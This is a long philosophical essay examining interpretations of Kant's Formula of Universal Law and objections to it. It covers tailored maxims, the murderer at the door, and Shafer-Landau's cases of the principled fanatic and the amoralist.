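Korsgaard denies that we can find the contradiction by assuming that a man who kills for revenge also wants to get away with it. We do not know that he does, and even if he does, that is a separate end, because he can have his revenge without escaping the consequences. If the argument depended on that wish, a killer willing to accept the consequences would be doing nothing wrong. She concedes that a contradiction of the required sort is hard to find here, and she says the same of suicide, since a man who kills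 himself to end his misery will end it whatever others do. She adds that Kant's second formula, the Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, easily handles such killings.

She defends Kant by saying that he built the test around the temptation to make an exception of oneself. Most people in everyday life are tempted by selfishness and taking advantage of others, so she does not think we can fault him for taking these as his model of wrongdoing. This defence is reasonable if the test is an aid to conscience, but it is a serious concession if universalisability alone is to fix the content of moral rules, because those rules must include one against killing people out of hatred.

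Herman's premise, that every agent must will his own continued agency, would show that killing from hatred is wrong. The killer could not will both his own continued agency and a law under which anyone who hates him may kill him. This holds even if he is ready to die, provided that "must will" describes what he is rationally committed to and not what he actually wants. But the argument then depends on his having that commitment, and neither his maxim nor the formula shows that he does.

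### Willing for oneself and for everyone

On Kleingeld's reading in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2017), a maxim fails the test if the agent cannot, without contradiction, will both that it be her own principle and that it be a universal law. Kant tells us to act only on a maxim that we can *at the same time* will as a universal law. Commentators usually leave out the words "at the same time" when they restate the formula, and then look for a contradiction within the world where everyone acts on the maxim, which Kleingeld thinks is the wrong place to look.

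The conflict is a contradiction in the ordinary sense. A person who wills that she eat chocolate and also wills that nobody eat chocolate wills something and its opposite, since "nobody" includes her. Similarly, the borrower wills that he get money by a false promise and also wills a world in which nobody can get money that way. Kleingeld finds the same thought in Kant's notes from the 1760s, where he describes theft as willing a thing from a private point of view and rejecting it from a public one.

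Kleingeld claims that this reading needs no substantive values, no essential purposes of the will and no account of the background conditions of human agency. In the borrower's case it does need somewhat less than its rivals, because we do not have to predict how trust would decay over the years as lenders shared their experiences. She has Kant assume that everyone knows the law to be in force, and nobody can make a real promise to repay if both sides already know that he will not. Even lenders with no memory would know the law, so their forgetfulness would not help the borrower. But the formula itself does not include this assumption, and we still have to suppose that lenders won't give their money away.

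Kleingeld's argument about the man who will not help others needs a more elaborate maxim. She gives him the maxim of never helping people in need while wanting them to help him when he needs it. He cannot will this for himself and also will a world in which nobody helps anyone. The contradiction is real, but it depends on including his wish for help in the maxim. She grants that a man who would neither give nor accept help does not face the same difficulty.

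Several critics said that the man's maxim is just never to help, and that his wish for help belongs to Kant's general account of human purposes. In reply, Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, added a second form of the question, which asks whether the agent can will the maxim as a universal law while also willing the means to his actual and possible future ends, as every finite rational being necessarily does. This form covers the shorter maxim, but it brings back a premise much like Korsgaard's essential purposes, which the original reading was meant to avoid. Walschots (2023), in *The Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, suggests that Kleingeld's view may have to be closer to Korsgaard's than she thinks. A note on the debate, *From volitional self-contradiction to moral deliberation*,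 classes Kleingeld's reading as formal, as opposed to substantive readings, which require a robust conception of rational agency. That contrast is hard to maintain once the test includes a claim about what all rational beings necessarily will.

The verdict on killing depends on the added premise. The man who hates his enemy can will, without contradiction, that he kill him and that everyone else kill their enemies. If he also necessarily wills the means to any end he might later have, he must will his own survival, so he can no longer will a law that puts it at risk. The added premise therefore rules out the killing, as Herman's did. It does not appear to be a moral premise, but we cannot derive it from the idea of a universal law.

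### A test of causes

Even if we agree on the contradiction, we can ask why it should make an action wrong. Wolf, in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law as a Test of Causality*, thinks the usual answers are incomplete. If we say that it is unfair to make an exception of oneself, we have used a moral input to justify the test. If we say that such a maxim is unreasonable, we still have to show that whatever is unreasonable is wrong. Wolf proposes that the formula directly tests whether a maxim can be the determining ground of an action, meaning its decisive cause, rather than whether the action is permissible.

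Wolf's argument starts from Kant's general view that grounds work according to laws. In his lectures, Kant gives the example of a stork whose arrival is followed by good weather. The stork is not the ground of the weather, because someone could have brought it on the mail coach without the weather changing. Likewise, if maxim *M* is the ground of action *A*, there must be a law that anyone who holds *M* does *A*. Wolf writes this as *L* = ∀*x* □(*Mx* → *Ax*), where the box means "necessarily". To universalise a maxim is to ask whether there could be such a law. If there could not, something other than the maxim determined the action, presumably an inclination.

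This gives universality a role that has nothing to do with morality, which is an advantage. But Wolf relies on the same fact about lenders as everyone else, since he says that nobody could apply for a loan on the borrower's maxim if no one trusted applicants. He distinguishes his reading from Korsgaard's by asking only whether the promise, as something suited to its purpose, could be made at all, not whether the borrower would get the money. It is doubtful that the answers to these two questions ever differ. Wolf's example of a harmless maxim is to shop on Tuesdays to avoid the weekend crowds, and he supposes that everyone could do this. If everyone did, the crowds would come on Tuesday and the trip would no longer suit its purpose, which is the same fault he finds in the promise. The maxim also wrongly fails on the practical reading if its purpose is to shop in peace.

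A causal result also doesn't establish what anyone should do. Wolf accepts that a moral verdict requires a further assumption, and that Kant argues only later in the *Groundwork* that the categorical imperative really binds us. Killing from hatred is also still a problem. A law under which everyone kills the people he hates seems possible, so the maxim would pass, and Wolf holds that a maxim that passes could be the ground of a morally worthy action. He might reply that hatred is an inclination, so the maxim does not decide the matter. But we would know that from knowing what hatred is, not from universalising the maxim. Wolf leaves the details of running the test to later work.

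The table lists what each reading needs besides the formula and the maxim.

| Reading | Factual input | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | How practices collapse when everyone abuses them | A separate account of rational willing, for killing and for refusing to help |
| Teleological | What instincts and practices are for | A reason why the agent must share those purposes |
| Practical | Whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it | A description that includes the purpose; security as part of that purpose, for killing; purposes essential to any will, for refusing to help |
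| Kleingeld, original version | How people respond to a law that they all know is in force | A description that includes the agent's wish for help |
| Kleingeld, expanded version | The same | A claim about what every finite rational being necessarily wills |
| Wolf | Whether the action could still follow from the maxim if everyone held it | A further premise that connects causes with right and wrong |

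## Which description of an action should be tested?

A maxim has to be worded before anyone can test it for contradiction. On the practical reading, the parent's maxim passes if it is about killing children who cry at night and fails if it is about killing people who disturb her sleep, and both phrases describe what she does. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe made this difficulty a general objection in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), writing that Kant's test is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of what someone does. Later critics, including Shafer-Landau, have repeated the objection. Anscombe thought Kant's convictions about lying were so intense that it never occurred to him to describe a lie more specifically, for instance as a lie told in certain circumstances.

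The objection arises because a universality test applies to principles, but people want it to help them choose acts, as *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014) explains. Every act falls under many principles, so we can't simply test one principle and apply the verdict to the act. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, recalls Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm up and down and, in doing so, pumps water into a cistern, poisons a water supply, poisons the people in a villa and kills a group of war criminals. All these descriptions are true, but they invite very different moral judgements.

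O'Neill points out that almost every approach to ethics faces this difficulty. Anscombe brought the same charge against Mill, and O'Neill doubts that the Aristotelian ethics Anscombe preferred can escape it. This is fair, but the problem is more serious for the claim that universalisability alone fixes the content of moral rules. An Aristotelian can say that a good upbringing teaches people which descriptions matter, an answer that is harder to give for someone who holds that the form of a law is enough.

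### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Suppose the borrower is called John Doe, and his maxim is "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get money." Very few people have that name, so if all of them lied to their lenders, the lenders would lose a little money and go on trusting everybody else. Promising would survive and John Doe could still use it, so his maxim wrongly passes the test. Adding detail to a maxim so that it passes is called *tailoring*.

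Kleingeld's assumption that everyone knows the law to be in force would stop this trick, because a lender who knew the law would turn away anyone who signed as John Doe. But the borrower could choose a detail that lenders cannot check, such as resolving to promise falsely only on mornings after he has dreamed of a heron. Freyenhagen's footballer tailors a maxim of violence in the same way.

Other maxims fail the test even though they are permissible. A woman plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty while other people are at church. If everyone did this, the courts would be full and she could not play. A collector buys toy trains and never sells any, but if nobody sold trains, he would have none to buy. Sensen (2014), in *Universalizing as a Moral Demand*, adds the customer who always pays his credit card bill on time. Card companies depend on the interest that other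 customers pay, so if everyone paid on time, there would be no credit cards.

Sensen also lists the refusal of bribes, since bribery would disappear if everyone refused. This example is weaker, because an official who refuses a bribe does not need bribery to continue, just as someone who helps the poor does not need poverty to continue. The tennis player, however, needs other people to stay away. Her maxim has the fault Korsgaard finds in the borrower's: the action achieves its purpose only because most people do not do it. Maxims like hers are *coordination maxims*, and they are innocent even though they work only if people do different things.

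A Kantian could correct these verdicts by deleting the name from John Doe's maxim and the hour from the tennis player's, but needs a reason for the deletions that someone could accept without already knowing which verdicts are right. Otherwise, we learn nothing from the test.

### What the agent is really acting on

In her earlier work on Kant, O'Neill holds that a maxim is the underlying intention on which a person acts. Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, quote her distinguishing it from "ancillary principles", which adapt the maxim to the agent's circumstances as he sees them. To find the underlying intention, we can ask, as Kantians do about the footballer's kick, what the agent would have done if some detail had been different. John Doe would have told the same lie if his name had been Richard Roe, so his name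 is not part of his maxim. The tennis player would switch to Tuesday afternoons if the courts were empty then. Her underlying intention might be to develop her talents, which everyone could do, and the collector's might be to enjoy old toys.

This removes the name without relying on any moral judgment. What a person would do in other circumstances is a psychological fact, though often a hard one to discover. Hoesch and Sticker note that Kant thought we can never know for certain which maxim someone acted on.

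It is hard to decide which level of intention to test. Suppose the borrower wants the money to feed his family. His underlying intention is to provide for them, which everyone could share, and the false promise is only his way of doing so when money is short. His maxim passes if we test only underlying intentions, but if we also test ancillary principles, the tennis player's ten o'clock maxim fails again. Asking what each would have done in other circumstances does not distinguish the borrower from the tennis player, because he would also have changed his plan if he could have raised the money honestly. We want to test his ancillary principle and not hers, and the obvious reason is that his involves deceiving somebody, but that reason comes from our knowledge of what matters morally, not from the idea of an underlying intention.

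Sensen thinks the appeal to general maxims is promising, but he has a similar worry. Kant often words maxims quite specifically, and if we adjust their generality until we get the results we want, the categorical imperative is no longer guiding us.

Barbara Herman's rules of moral salience could supply the missing reason. A person who has learned them notices that a false promise involves deception, so he includes the deception in his maxim. Nothing about an hour of tennis calls for moral attention, so the player does not need to run the test. The rules help less with John Doe, because a rule that requires him to include the deception does not require him to leave out his name. To exclude the name, we still need O'Neill's question about what he would have done under another name.

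These rules are the modest moral input that the Kantian reply to Hegel already needed. Herman says that they do not themselves generate duties, and O'Neill compares them to an early warning system. Vaccarino Bremner explains that the test cannot itself identify the morally relevant features of a situation, because it judges maxims that somebody has formulated after deciding which features matter. Jonathan Dancy likewise says that the categorical imperative does not test whether a consideration is morally relevant.

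O'Neill asks what shows that the rules pick out the right features. Herman looks for their foundation in the moral law, so that they do not just record what a particular society happens to teach. But if the moral law is the Formula of Universal Law, we need the rules to apply the principle that is supposed to justify them. If it is some richer idea, such as respect for persons, then we are using that idea to select the descriptions. O'Neill also shares Freyenhagen's doubt about how much the test still contributes.

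She thinks Kant offers help with this in the *Critique of Judgement*, where he distinguishes determining judgement, which applies a given concept to a case, from reflecting judgement, which starts with the case and looks for a concept. Asking whether a bird is a chaffinch calls for determining judgement, while working out what sort of bird it is calls for reflecting judgement. Finding a relevant description of an action also seems to call for reflecting judgement. But O'Neill notes that Kant introduces the distinction for theoretical judgements. The borrower also cannot tell from the distinction alone whether he has found the right description.

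### Making an exception for oneself

Sensen himself proposes that the agent should ask a different question, namely whether he is trying to exempt himself from a rule that he regards as objectively necessary. He starts from a passage in which Kant says that when we violate a duty, we do not really will our maxim as a universal law, but want the opposite law to remain in force and allow ourselves an exception (4:424). Sensen infers that a contradiction matters only because it helps us detect such an exception.

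The last condition protects innocent people who do something unusual. A driver who takes a side road to avoid a traffic jam does not think that other drivers are all obliged to stay in the jam. The tennis player does not believe that everyone must be in church at ten, and the prompt customer does not believe that people must run up debts. But a driver who uses the emergency lane because he feels superior is exempting himself from a rule he expects others to follow. John Doe also makes an exception of himself, and he shows this by writing his own name into the maxim. He wants borrowers in general to keep their promises because he needs lenders to trust them.

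This handles both kinds of error, but it depends on knowing which rules are necessary. A swindler may sincerely think that promises are for fools. If only the rules he regards as necessary count, he is not exempting himself from any. Sensen therefore needs rules that really are necessary, and he uses Kant's two kinds of contradiction to find them. Human beings must expect to need help at some point, so a rule of helping is necessary. They must be safe from killing to live at all, so a rule against killing is necessary too. But we have to word these rules before we can test them, so the problem of description now arises for the rule instead of the agent's maxim. The clerk who swears falsely to a persecuting government could accept a rule of keeping oaths except to persecutors, and then he would not be making an exception to it.

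Sensen also relies on moral input. He interprets the universal-law test through the Formula of Humanity, from which he takes the idea that nobody should exalt himself above others and that everyone has an equal, high importance. We can use facts about human needs to work out what would happen if people killed one another freely, but those facts give me a duty not to kill you only if your needs count as well as mine. Sensen thinks this equality is what the categorical imperative meant all along. But he says Kant would agree with his critics that the rule is empty by itself and needs material from general knowledge of human beings.

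### The egoist who pays his debts

The replies so far are attempts to find the one right maxim for an act. Parfit objects that we may learn little about the act even from the right maxim. An egoist has a single maxim, to do whatever would be best for himself. He could not will this as a universal law, since other people would then harm him whenever it benefited them. But he acts on the same maxim when he steals because he can get away with it, pays his debts because he can't avoid it, and puts on a warm coat because it is cold. If it is wrong to act on a maxim that fails the test, he seems to act wrongly even when he pays his debts or wears the coat. Parfit calls such maxims mixed, and he thinks they give us reason to test the morally relevant description of each act rather than general policies.

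Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm reply that the Formula of Universal Law tests maxims, not acts, so the egoist's policy can be wrong even if the payment is not. Parfit anticipated this sort of defence. He says that even if we judge only the egoist's way of acting, there is nothing wrong with how the egoist puts on his coat, or with how another man acts when he risks his life to pull a child from a river because he hopes for a reward.

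Hoesch and Sticker disagree with him. An egoist who takes medicine for a cold would take it even if he learned that a dying person needed the last dose. The man at the river would have thrown the child in himself for a reward. So both act defectively, although what they do is harmless or admirable. Herman makes a similar point about a reformed gangster, who regrets the person he was and the things he could easily have done, as well as what he did. This seems right, and it is a good reason for ethics to evaluate policies.

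We still have to work out which acts are permissible. Hoesch and Sticker think this is the most pressing form of Parfit's objection, because a mixed maxim can fail the test without showing whether a particular act done on it is wrong. O'Neill sometimes says that judgements about acts are only a derivative part of Kant's theory, but people who consult a moral principle usually want to know what to do. Pogge and Nyholm propose that an act is permissible if somebody *could* do it on at least one maxim that passes. An honest person could pay the debt on a maxim of repaying what he owes, so the egoist is also permitted to pay it.

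This proposal is vulnerable to tailored maxims. Parfit imagines a thief whose maxim is to steal wallets from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The maxim would hardly ever apply, so the thief could will it as a universal law without fearing for his own wallet. If he would have robbed the woman whatever she was reading, this is not his actual maxim, but the proposal only requires that someone could do the act on this maxim. Since we can invent a similarly narrow maxim for any act, the proposal would make everything permissible.

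Nyholm answers that maxims are by definition very general. Hoesch and Sticker object that general maxims tend to fail the test if people mean them without exceptions. For example, someone who keeps his promises to friends no matter what might lend a friend money for luxuries when he owes it to a creditor in need, and nobody could will to be that creditor. If the maxim has the unstated condition that nothing else of moral importance is at stake, it gives no guidance where people most want it.

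Hoesch and Sticker's own solution is to allow only morally relevant features into the maxim, though not necessarily all of them. This excludes strawberries, Spinoza and the name John Doe. They define a relevant feature as one that affects our reasons for willing some state of affairs. When someone might receive a benefit, for example, it matters how badly off she is, whether others need or deserve it more, and whether she helped to produce it, but her sex and race do not matter. They accept that we must be able to judge some things better than others before we use the formula, and say that duties appear only afterwards. But a judgement about who deserves a benefit is a moral input even if it does not state a duty. They acknowledge that needing a notion of moral relevance could be a serious problem for Kantians who emphasise that the formula is formal.

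### The murderer's question

In a 1797 essay, Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Philosophers call this the case of the murderer at the door, although Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, points out that Kant does not mention a door. Nor does Benjamin Constant, whose accusation of absolutism prompted the essay. If Kant thought of the householder's answer simply as a lie, the case illustrates Anscombe's complaint well, because the answer is also an attempt to save a friend.

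In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that the universal-law test permits this lie if we describe it properly, although she thinks the Formula of Humanity forbids it. Lying usually fails the practical test for the same reason the borrower's promise does. But a murderer who asks a householder for information has to conceal why he wants it, and he assumes the householder takes him for an ordinary visitor. Even if it were a universal law that people lie to murderers they have seen through, and the murderer knew this, he would not expect a lie, because he would not think the householder had seen through him. The maxim of lying to a deceiver therefore passes the test.

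The murderer's deceit probably does not belong in the maxim. The householder would surely have told the same lie if the murderer had come with a drawn sword and announced his purpose, so we should remove the deceit for the same reason we removed John Doe's name. Timmermann objects that the right to lie should not depend on whether the murderer is honest about his intentions, and adds that in the traditional versions of the story the murderer pursues his victim openly, weapon in hand. Korsgaard concedes in a note that her argument does not cover a murderer who announces his purpose. She thinks the householder must then refuse to answer, unless the murderer forces an answer from him, and she has a separate argument for allowing the lie in that case. But she also says that a refusal will almost inevitably make the murderer suspect the truth.

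*Lying, Deception and Kant* extends the difficulty to deception without words. Someone fleeing a gunman might use his hat as false evidence of where he is. If everyone did this, the gunman would shoot everywhere except under the hat. The maxim therefore fails the test when it should pass. We cannot avoid this result by describing the trick as a reply to deceit, because the gunman is not hiding anything.

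Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, objects that Korsgaard's argument fails even when the murderer does conceal his purpose. If the law is that everyone lies to murderers, the murderer can reason that people who are talking to a murderer always lie, that this householder is talking to one, and that he will therefore lie. It makes no difference that the householder is supposed not to know. Korsgaard gets her result only if the maxim is to lie to people one *believes* to be murderers. So the verdict depends on whether the maxim mentions the murderer himself or the householder's belief about him. (A computer program has since proved a verdict on the case, but from a maxim that its author had to write down first.)

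Pruss argues that maxims are normally about the facts, not the agent's beliefs. Someone who values learning from the wise wants teachers who really are wise, not teachers she thinks are wise. To help the householder carry out his maxim, we would correct any mistakes he made about who was a murderer. Pruss also describes a drug that cures one disease but kills patients with a rarer disease that doctors easily mistake for the first. A doctor who knows her patient has the curable disease may prescribe the drug. But if every doctor who *thought* she knew this did the same, the deaths would outweigh the cures, so a maxim about what doctors think they know would fail.

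The drug example is less decisive than it looks, since a doctor who knows that equally confident colleagues are often mistaken has reason to doubt her own diagnosis. Kant also words the borrower's maxim in terms of belief: "when I believe I am short of money". Pruss's version also has the strange consequence that, under a law of lying to murderers, people would have to lie even to murderers they had no reason to suspect. He accepts this and says that in the imagined world a law of nature makes them lie without acting on any maxim. But it is hard to see why the householder should be guided by such a world, when his own policy did not cover lying to people he had no suspicions about.

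Changing the purpose in the maxim can also change the verdict. Korsgaard remarks that the householder's real policy is to say whatever will conceal the truth. If everyone followed it, a murderer would hear "he is not here" whether or not the speaker was hiding his victim, so he would learn nothing from the answer. A householder whose purpose was to avoid giving his friend away would succeed, even if the murderer stood there with a drawn sword, but one who wanted the murderer to believe him and leave would fail, because the murderer would have no reason to believe him and might search the house. Most householders would have both purposes, and the Formula of Universal Law does not determine which belongs in the maxim.

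## What are Shafer-Landau's objections to the test?

Russ Shafer-Landau shares Anscombe's worry about descriptions, but he also has objections that would remain even if Kantians solved that problem. In chapters 11 and 12 of his textbook *The Fundamentals of Ethics* (first published in 2009), he argues that a maxim can pass the universal-law test even though the action is plainly wicked and nobody disputes the maxim's wording. He also doubts Kant's claim that people who act immorally are irrational.

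### A test in three steps

Shafer-Landau calls Kant's formula the principle of universalizability. SuperSummary's *The Fundamentals of Ethics*, a study guide to his book, quotes it as "an act is morally acceptable if, and only if, its maxim is universalizable". A maxim, in his sense, states what a person intends to do and why. To test it, the agent formulates the maxim, imagines a world in which everyone supports and acts on it, and then asks whether he could achieve his goal in that world. Knowt's *The Fundamentals of Ethics*, a set of study notes, gives the example of a compulsive gambler who gets money by making a false promise. The gambler's maxim fails for the same reason as the borrower's.

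The phrase "if, and only if" joins two claims. The "if" claim is that every act with a universalisable maxim is acceptable, so one wicked maxim that passes the test refutes it. The "only if" claim is that every acceptable act has a universalisable maxim, so one innocent maxim that fails the test refutes it.

Shafer-Landau's last step is close to Korsgaard's practical reading of the contradiction in conception. But Kant then asks whether the agent could rationally will the law, which is the test for a contradiction in the will. Neither SuperSummary nor Knowt lists this question among Shafer-Landau's steps. In *Immanuel Kant's ethics*, lecture slides that draw on the book, Hendricks (2018) also asks whether the goal is achievable, and introduces contradictions of willing only when discussing Kant's own examples.

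This affects the case of the man who will not help others. Hendricks words his maxim as not helping people in need, even when he has the means, because he wants to keep his money and time to himself. In a world where everyone acted on this maxim he would keep both, so it wrongly passes the three steps. Kant rejects it because the man cannot also will that nobody help him. A Kantian could therefore object that a counterexample to Shafer-Landau's version does not count against Kant's own test, so we have to check the important counterexamples against both.

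### "What if everyone did that?"

Before introducing Kant's principle, Shafer-Landau discusses two questions people often ask to show someone that he is acting unfairly. One is "How would you like it if I did that to you?", which is a form of the golden rule. This test makes morality depend on what the agent likes, so it would allow a masochist to inflict pain on others. It also gives no guidance about acts that affect only the agent.

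The other question is "What if everyone did that?" Shafer-Landau objects that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If we describe sex between two men as sex that cannot produce children, it looks wrong, because the human race would end if everyone did the same. It looks fine if we describe it as something enjoyable that consenting adults do together, because everyone could do that without disaster. Knowt adds that the reasoning in the first case would also condemn celibacy.

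Kant's principle handles this example better than the popular question does. If the men's goal is pleasure or closeness, they would achieve it in the imagined world under either description. The human race would eventually die out, but the third step tests only whether the men could achieve their goal, and extinction would not prevent that.

The difficulty returns when the goal itself depends on what other people do. The teaching slides *Kant's Categorical Imperative* give the example of a maxim of having no children and spending one's life making the world better for future generations. If everyone acted on it, there would be no future generations, so the maxim fails, though it is innocent and even admirable. But a woman who lives this way could also describe her maxim as choosing the work in which she can do the most good. Everyone could act on that maxim and achieve its goal, since some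 people would do the most good by raising children.

On the narrower description, the woman's life is a counterexample to the "only if" claim, because it is acceptable but her maxim fails. If both descriptions are fair, the principle has a further problem, because it assumes that each act has exactly one maxim. If an act has two maxims and only one is universalisable, the principle implies that the act is both acceptable and unacceptable. This problem affects both halves of the principle, and to answer it a Kantian has to give a reason to choose one maxim.

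According to SuperSummary, Shafer-Landau also points out that to ban a kind of action absolutely, we would first have to confirm that none of the maxims on which someone might do it is universalisable. Kant's ban on lying would therefore need an argument about every possible maxim of lying, and his discussion of the borrower covers only one. This is more a reason to think Kant misapplied the principle than an objection to it, since someone could accept the universal-law test and still believe that the householder may lie to the murderer.

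### The principled fanatic

The chapter's opening examples are all of people who exploit rules that benefit everyone. Knowt lists a man who spends the money he owes in tax on a holiday, and people who cheat in exams or speed in traffic. These people need others to obey the rules they break, and a universality test is good at finding this kind of wrongdoing.

Shafer-Landau's example of a fanatic is a committed Nazi, whose maxim we might word as killing Jews in order to rid the country of them. The Nazi wants everyone to act on this maxim, so he does not exploit anyone's restraint. In the imagined world he would achieve his goal sooner, so the maxim passes all three steps. But the killing is monstrous, so the "if" claim is false.

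The fanatic's case resembles killing from hatred. Korsgaard excused the test for missing such killing because Kant designed it for people tempted to make exceptions of themselves. That excuse is less convincing here, because the fanatic is not tempted in that way and his kind of wrongdoing is serious. Gardner (2008), in *Moving Beyond Universalizability*, says that the principle leaves its user "mute in the face of fanaticism".

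It is logically possible for everyone to act on the Nazi's maxim, even if "everyone" includes the victims, because a Jewish person could help exterminate Jews or kill himself for that purpose. We feel sure that nobody in that position could rationally will this, but that is a claim about the will, so we need the part of Kant's test that Shafer-Landau's three steps leave out.

### Could the fanatic will it?

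Kant's argument about helping relies on the fact that the prosperous man may one day need help himself, for example if he becomes poor. The Nazi does not think he runs a similar risk, because he defines being Jewish by ancestry, which bad luck cannot change. If he is sure of his own ancestry, he can will that everyone kill Jews without willing a threat to his own life.

A Kantian could describe the maxim more broadly, as killing people one considers harmful to the nation. The Nazi would then have reason to worry, because opinions about who is harmful can change. But this reply works only if the broader description is his real maxim, and a Nazi obsessed with ancestry may have no such general policy.

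A better reply is that a law has to hold whoever the agent turns out to be. If the Nazi wills that everyone kill Jews, he must will that others kill him if he is Jewish. This follows from Hare's thesis about like cases. If we add that every rational being necessarily wills his own survival, the Nazi cannot will his law even for the imaginary case in which he is a victim.

This argument rules out too much. A person who accepts that people may kill an attacker in self-defence must also accept that others may kill him if he attacks them. If he necessarily wills his own survival in every imaginary case, he cannot will this law either, and killing in self-defence becomes wrong. The same argument would rule out executing murderers, which Kant himself thought the state should do. A Kantian will want to say that the attacker and the murderer, unlike the Nazi's victims, have done something to lose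 their protection. That is surely correct, but it brings a moral judgement into the test.

Without the claim about survival, the outcome of the test depends on what the Nazi would actually accept. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare tries to make him consider this seriously. He imagines showing a Nazi forged documents that seem to prove he is the child of Jewish parents, and asking whether he now thinks that he and his family should go to a concentration camp. We then admit that the documents are forged and ask whether he still thinks as he did before, now that he has faced the possibility. Hare expects most Nazis would change their minds.

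Most probably would, but Hare admits that someone might hold the ideal so sincerely that he would accept death for himself and his family, and that nothing in the logic of moral language shows such a person to be mistaken. The masochist causes the same difficulty for the golden rule. Both men are willing to suffer what they do to others, so asking them to imagine changing places has no effect.

A strict Kantian could not rely on Hare's demand, because its success depends on what each Nazi would want if he were the victim.

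J. L. Mackie distinguished three stages of universalisation, which help to show how much we would have to add to the test to defeat the fanatic. At the first stage, we treat the mere difference between one person and another as irrelevant. Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* notes that a strong man could still endorse ruthless competition and the survival of the fittest as a principle for everyone. At the second stage, we put ourselves in other people's places, so the strong man would have to ask how he would like his principle if he were weak. The fanatic survives this stage because he keeps his ideal when he imagines being the victim. At the third stage, we also take on the other person's desires and ideals and look for a principle acceptable from every point of view. The fanatic fails only here, because his victim wants to live and does not share his ideal.

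Hare's later theory makes a similar demand by giving equal weight to everyone's preferences. On that theory, the Nazi could justify killing only if his desire to kill were stronger than his victims' combined desires to live, and Hare did not expect anyone to have so strong a desire. This argument should persuade anyone who accepts that the victims' preferences count equally. But the Nazi denies this, and he can do so while applying his principle to everyone, including himself.

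### Is the fanatic irrational in some other way?

Real fanatics usually hold absurd beliefs. The Nazis believed many falsehoods about Jews, and a Kantian could reasonably say that their maxims depended on these falsehoods. Kant treated fanaticism as a failure of reason. Katsafanas writes in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* that Kant and other Enlightenment philosophers thought fanatics are unwaveringly committed to an ideal, refuse to examine it rationally, and claim some non-rational authority for it.

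Katsafanas describes Charles Freeman, a nineteenth-century farmer and mail carrier in Massachusetts who killed his young daughter because he believed God required it. He expected her to rise from the dead on the third day. When she did not, he was untroubled. He explained that scripture uses "day" in a special sense and that he did not know how long such a day lasted. He told the family's doctor that he would kill his other child if God required that too.

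Freeman's maxim might have been to do whatever God commands, in order to obey him. Everyone could act on this maxim and succeed in obeying God, so it passes the test. Freeman's irrationality lies instead in his confidence that God had commanded the killing. Katsafanas emphasises that this kind of defect is local, since fanatics often reason quite well about everything except the one point they will not question. They can reason consistently, and even ingeniously, from their premises.

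So a Kantian may well be able to show that a fanatic is irrational, but by examining the evidence for his beliefs, not by universalising his maxim. His irrationality would also be a poor explanation of why the killing was wrong. Katsafanas points out that someone can hold an ideal with the same unreasonable certainty and still be peaceful and tolerant. He calls such a person a true believer, and argues that fanaticism requires more, including values the fanatic treats as sacred and a group he identifies with.

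Correcting factual errors would not help with every fanatic, either. A man might believe nothing false about another people and still think that their lives do not matter compared with his own people's glory. Shafer-Landau needs only one such man for his counterexample, and the man can be hypothetical, because the "if" claim is meant to cover every possible maxim.

### Integrity in a bad cause

According to SuperSummary, Kantians value integrity in the way that utilitarians value benevolence. A person with integrity acts on his principles even when it would be easier not to. Shafer-Landau objects that integrity has no moral worth unless the principles are good. For example, a Nazi guard who refuses a bribe to let a prisoner escape has more integrity than one who takes it, but the prisoner would be much better off with the guard who takes it.

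*The Limitations of Kant's Perspective (2013)*, a student's essay on the chapter, goes further and says that a white supremacist's integrity makes him worse. This is plausible in many cases, because a half-hearted racist will do less harm. Kant agrees about coolness, a closely related quality, which he says near the beginning of the *Groundwork* makes a scoundrel more dangerous and more abominable. He holds that only a good will is good without qualification.

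A further example comes from the history of the word "fanatic". Katsafanas recalls that defenders of slavery accused abolitionists of fanaticism, and that abolitionists accused them of the same. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, answered that if fanaticism meant feeling the sufferings of others, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics" at large. Both sides could be steadfast and consistent, so we have to consider slavery itself to say which was right.

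This objection weakens one reason for believing the "if" half of Shafer-Landau's principle. The reason is that a person who acts on a universalisable maxim must be acting well, because he is consistent and asks for no special treatment. If consistency in a bad cause is worth nothing, then passing a test of consistency does not guarantee that an act is good. The objection does not provide a new counterexample to either half of the principle.

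A defender of Kant can answer that the test is about fairness as well as consistency. Hendricks gives both as reasons to care whether a maxim is universalisable, and says that a person whose maxim fails is unfairly making an exception for himself. But the fanatic makes no exception for himself. He is grossly unfair in another sense, since he denies his victims the consideration he gives to other people. If the Kantian means this broader kind of fairness, he has to explain why everyone is entitled to equal consideration, and the three steps do not explain this.

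### The amoralist

Shafer-Landau's remaining objection concerns the person who knows that an act is wrong and doesn't care. In what Shafer-Landau calls the Amoralist's Challenge, this person reasons that doing his duty is rational only when it gets him what he wants. Sometimes it doesn't, and he concludes that he may then rationally do wrong.

Kant would say that the amoralist recognises only hypothetical imperatives, and that moral requirements are categorical. But this merely states the disagreement, because the amoralist doubts that reason issues any commands of that kind. Kant needs an argument, and Shafer-Landau presents one under the title "Argument for the Irrationality of Immorality". Its reasoning is as follows:

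1. If you are rational, you are consistent.
2. If you are consistent, you obey the principle of universalizability.
3. If you obey the principle of universalizability, you act morally.
4. So if you are rational, you act morally.
5. So if you act immorally, you are irrational.

The conclusions follow from the premises. The fanatic is a counterexample to premise 3, because he obeys the principle and acts immorally. Premise 3 applies the "if" claim to a person instead of an act, so anyone who accepts the counterexample to one has to reject the other. Shafer-Landau therefore has to dispute premise 3 even if he grants the first two.

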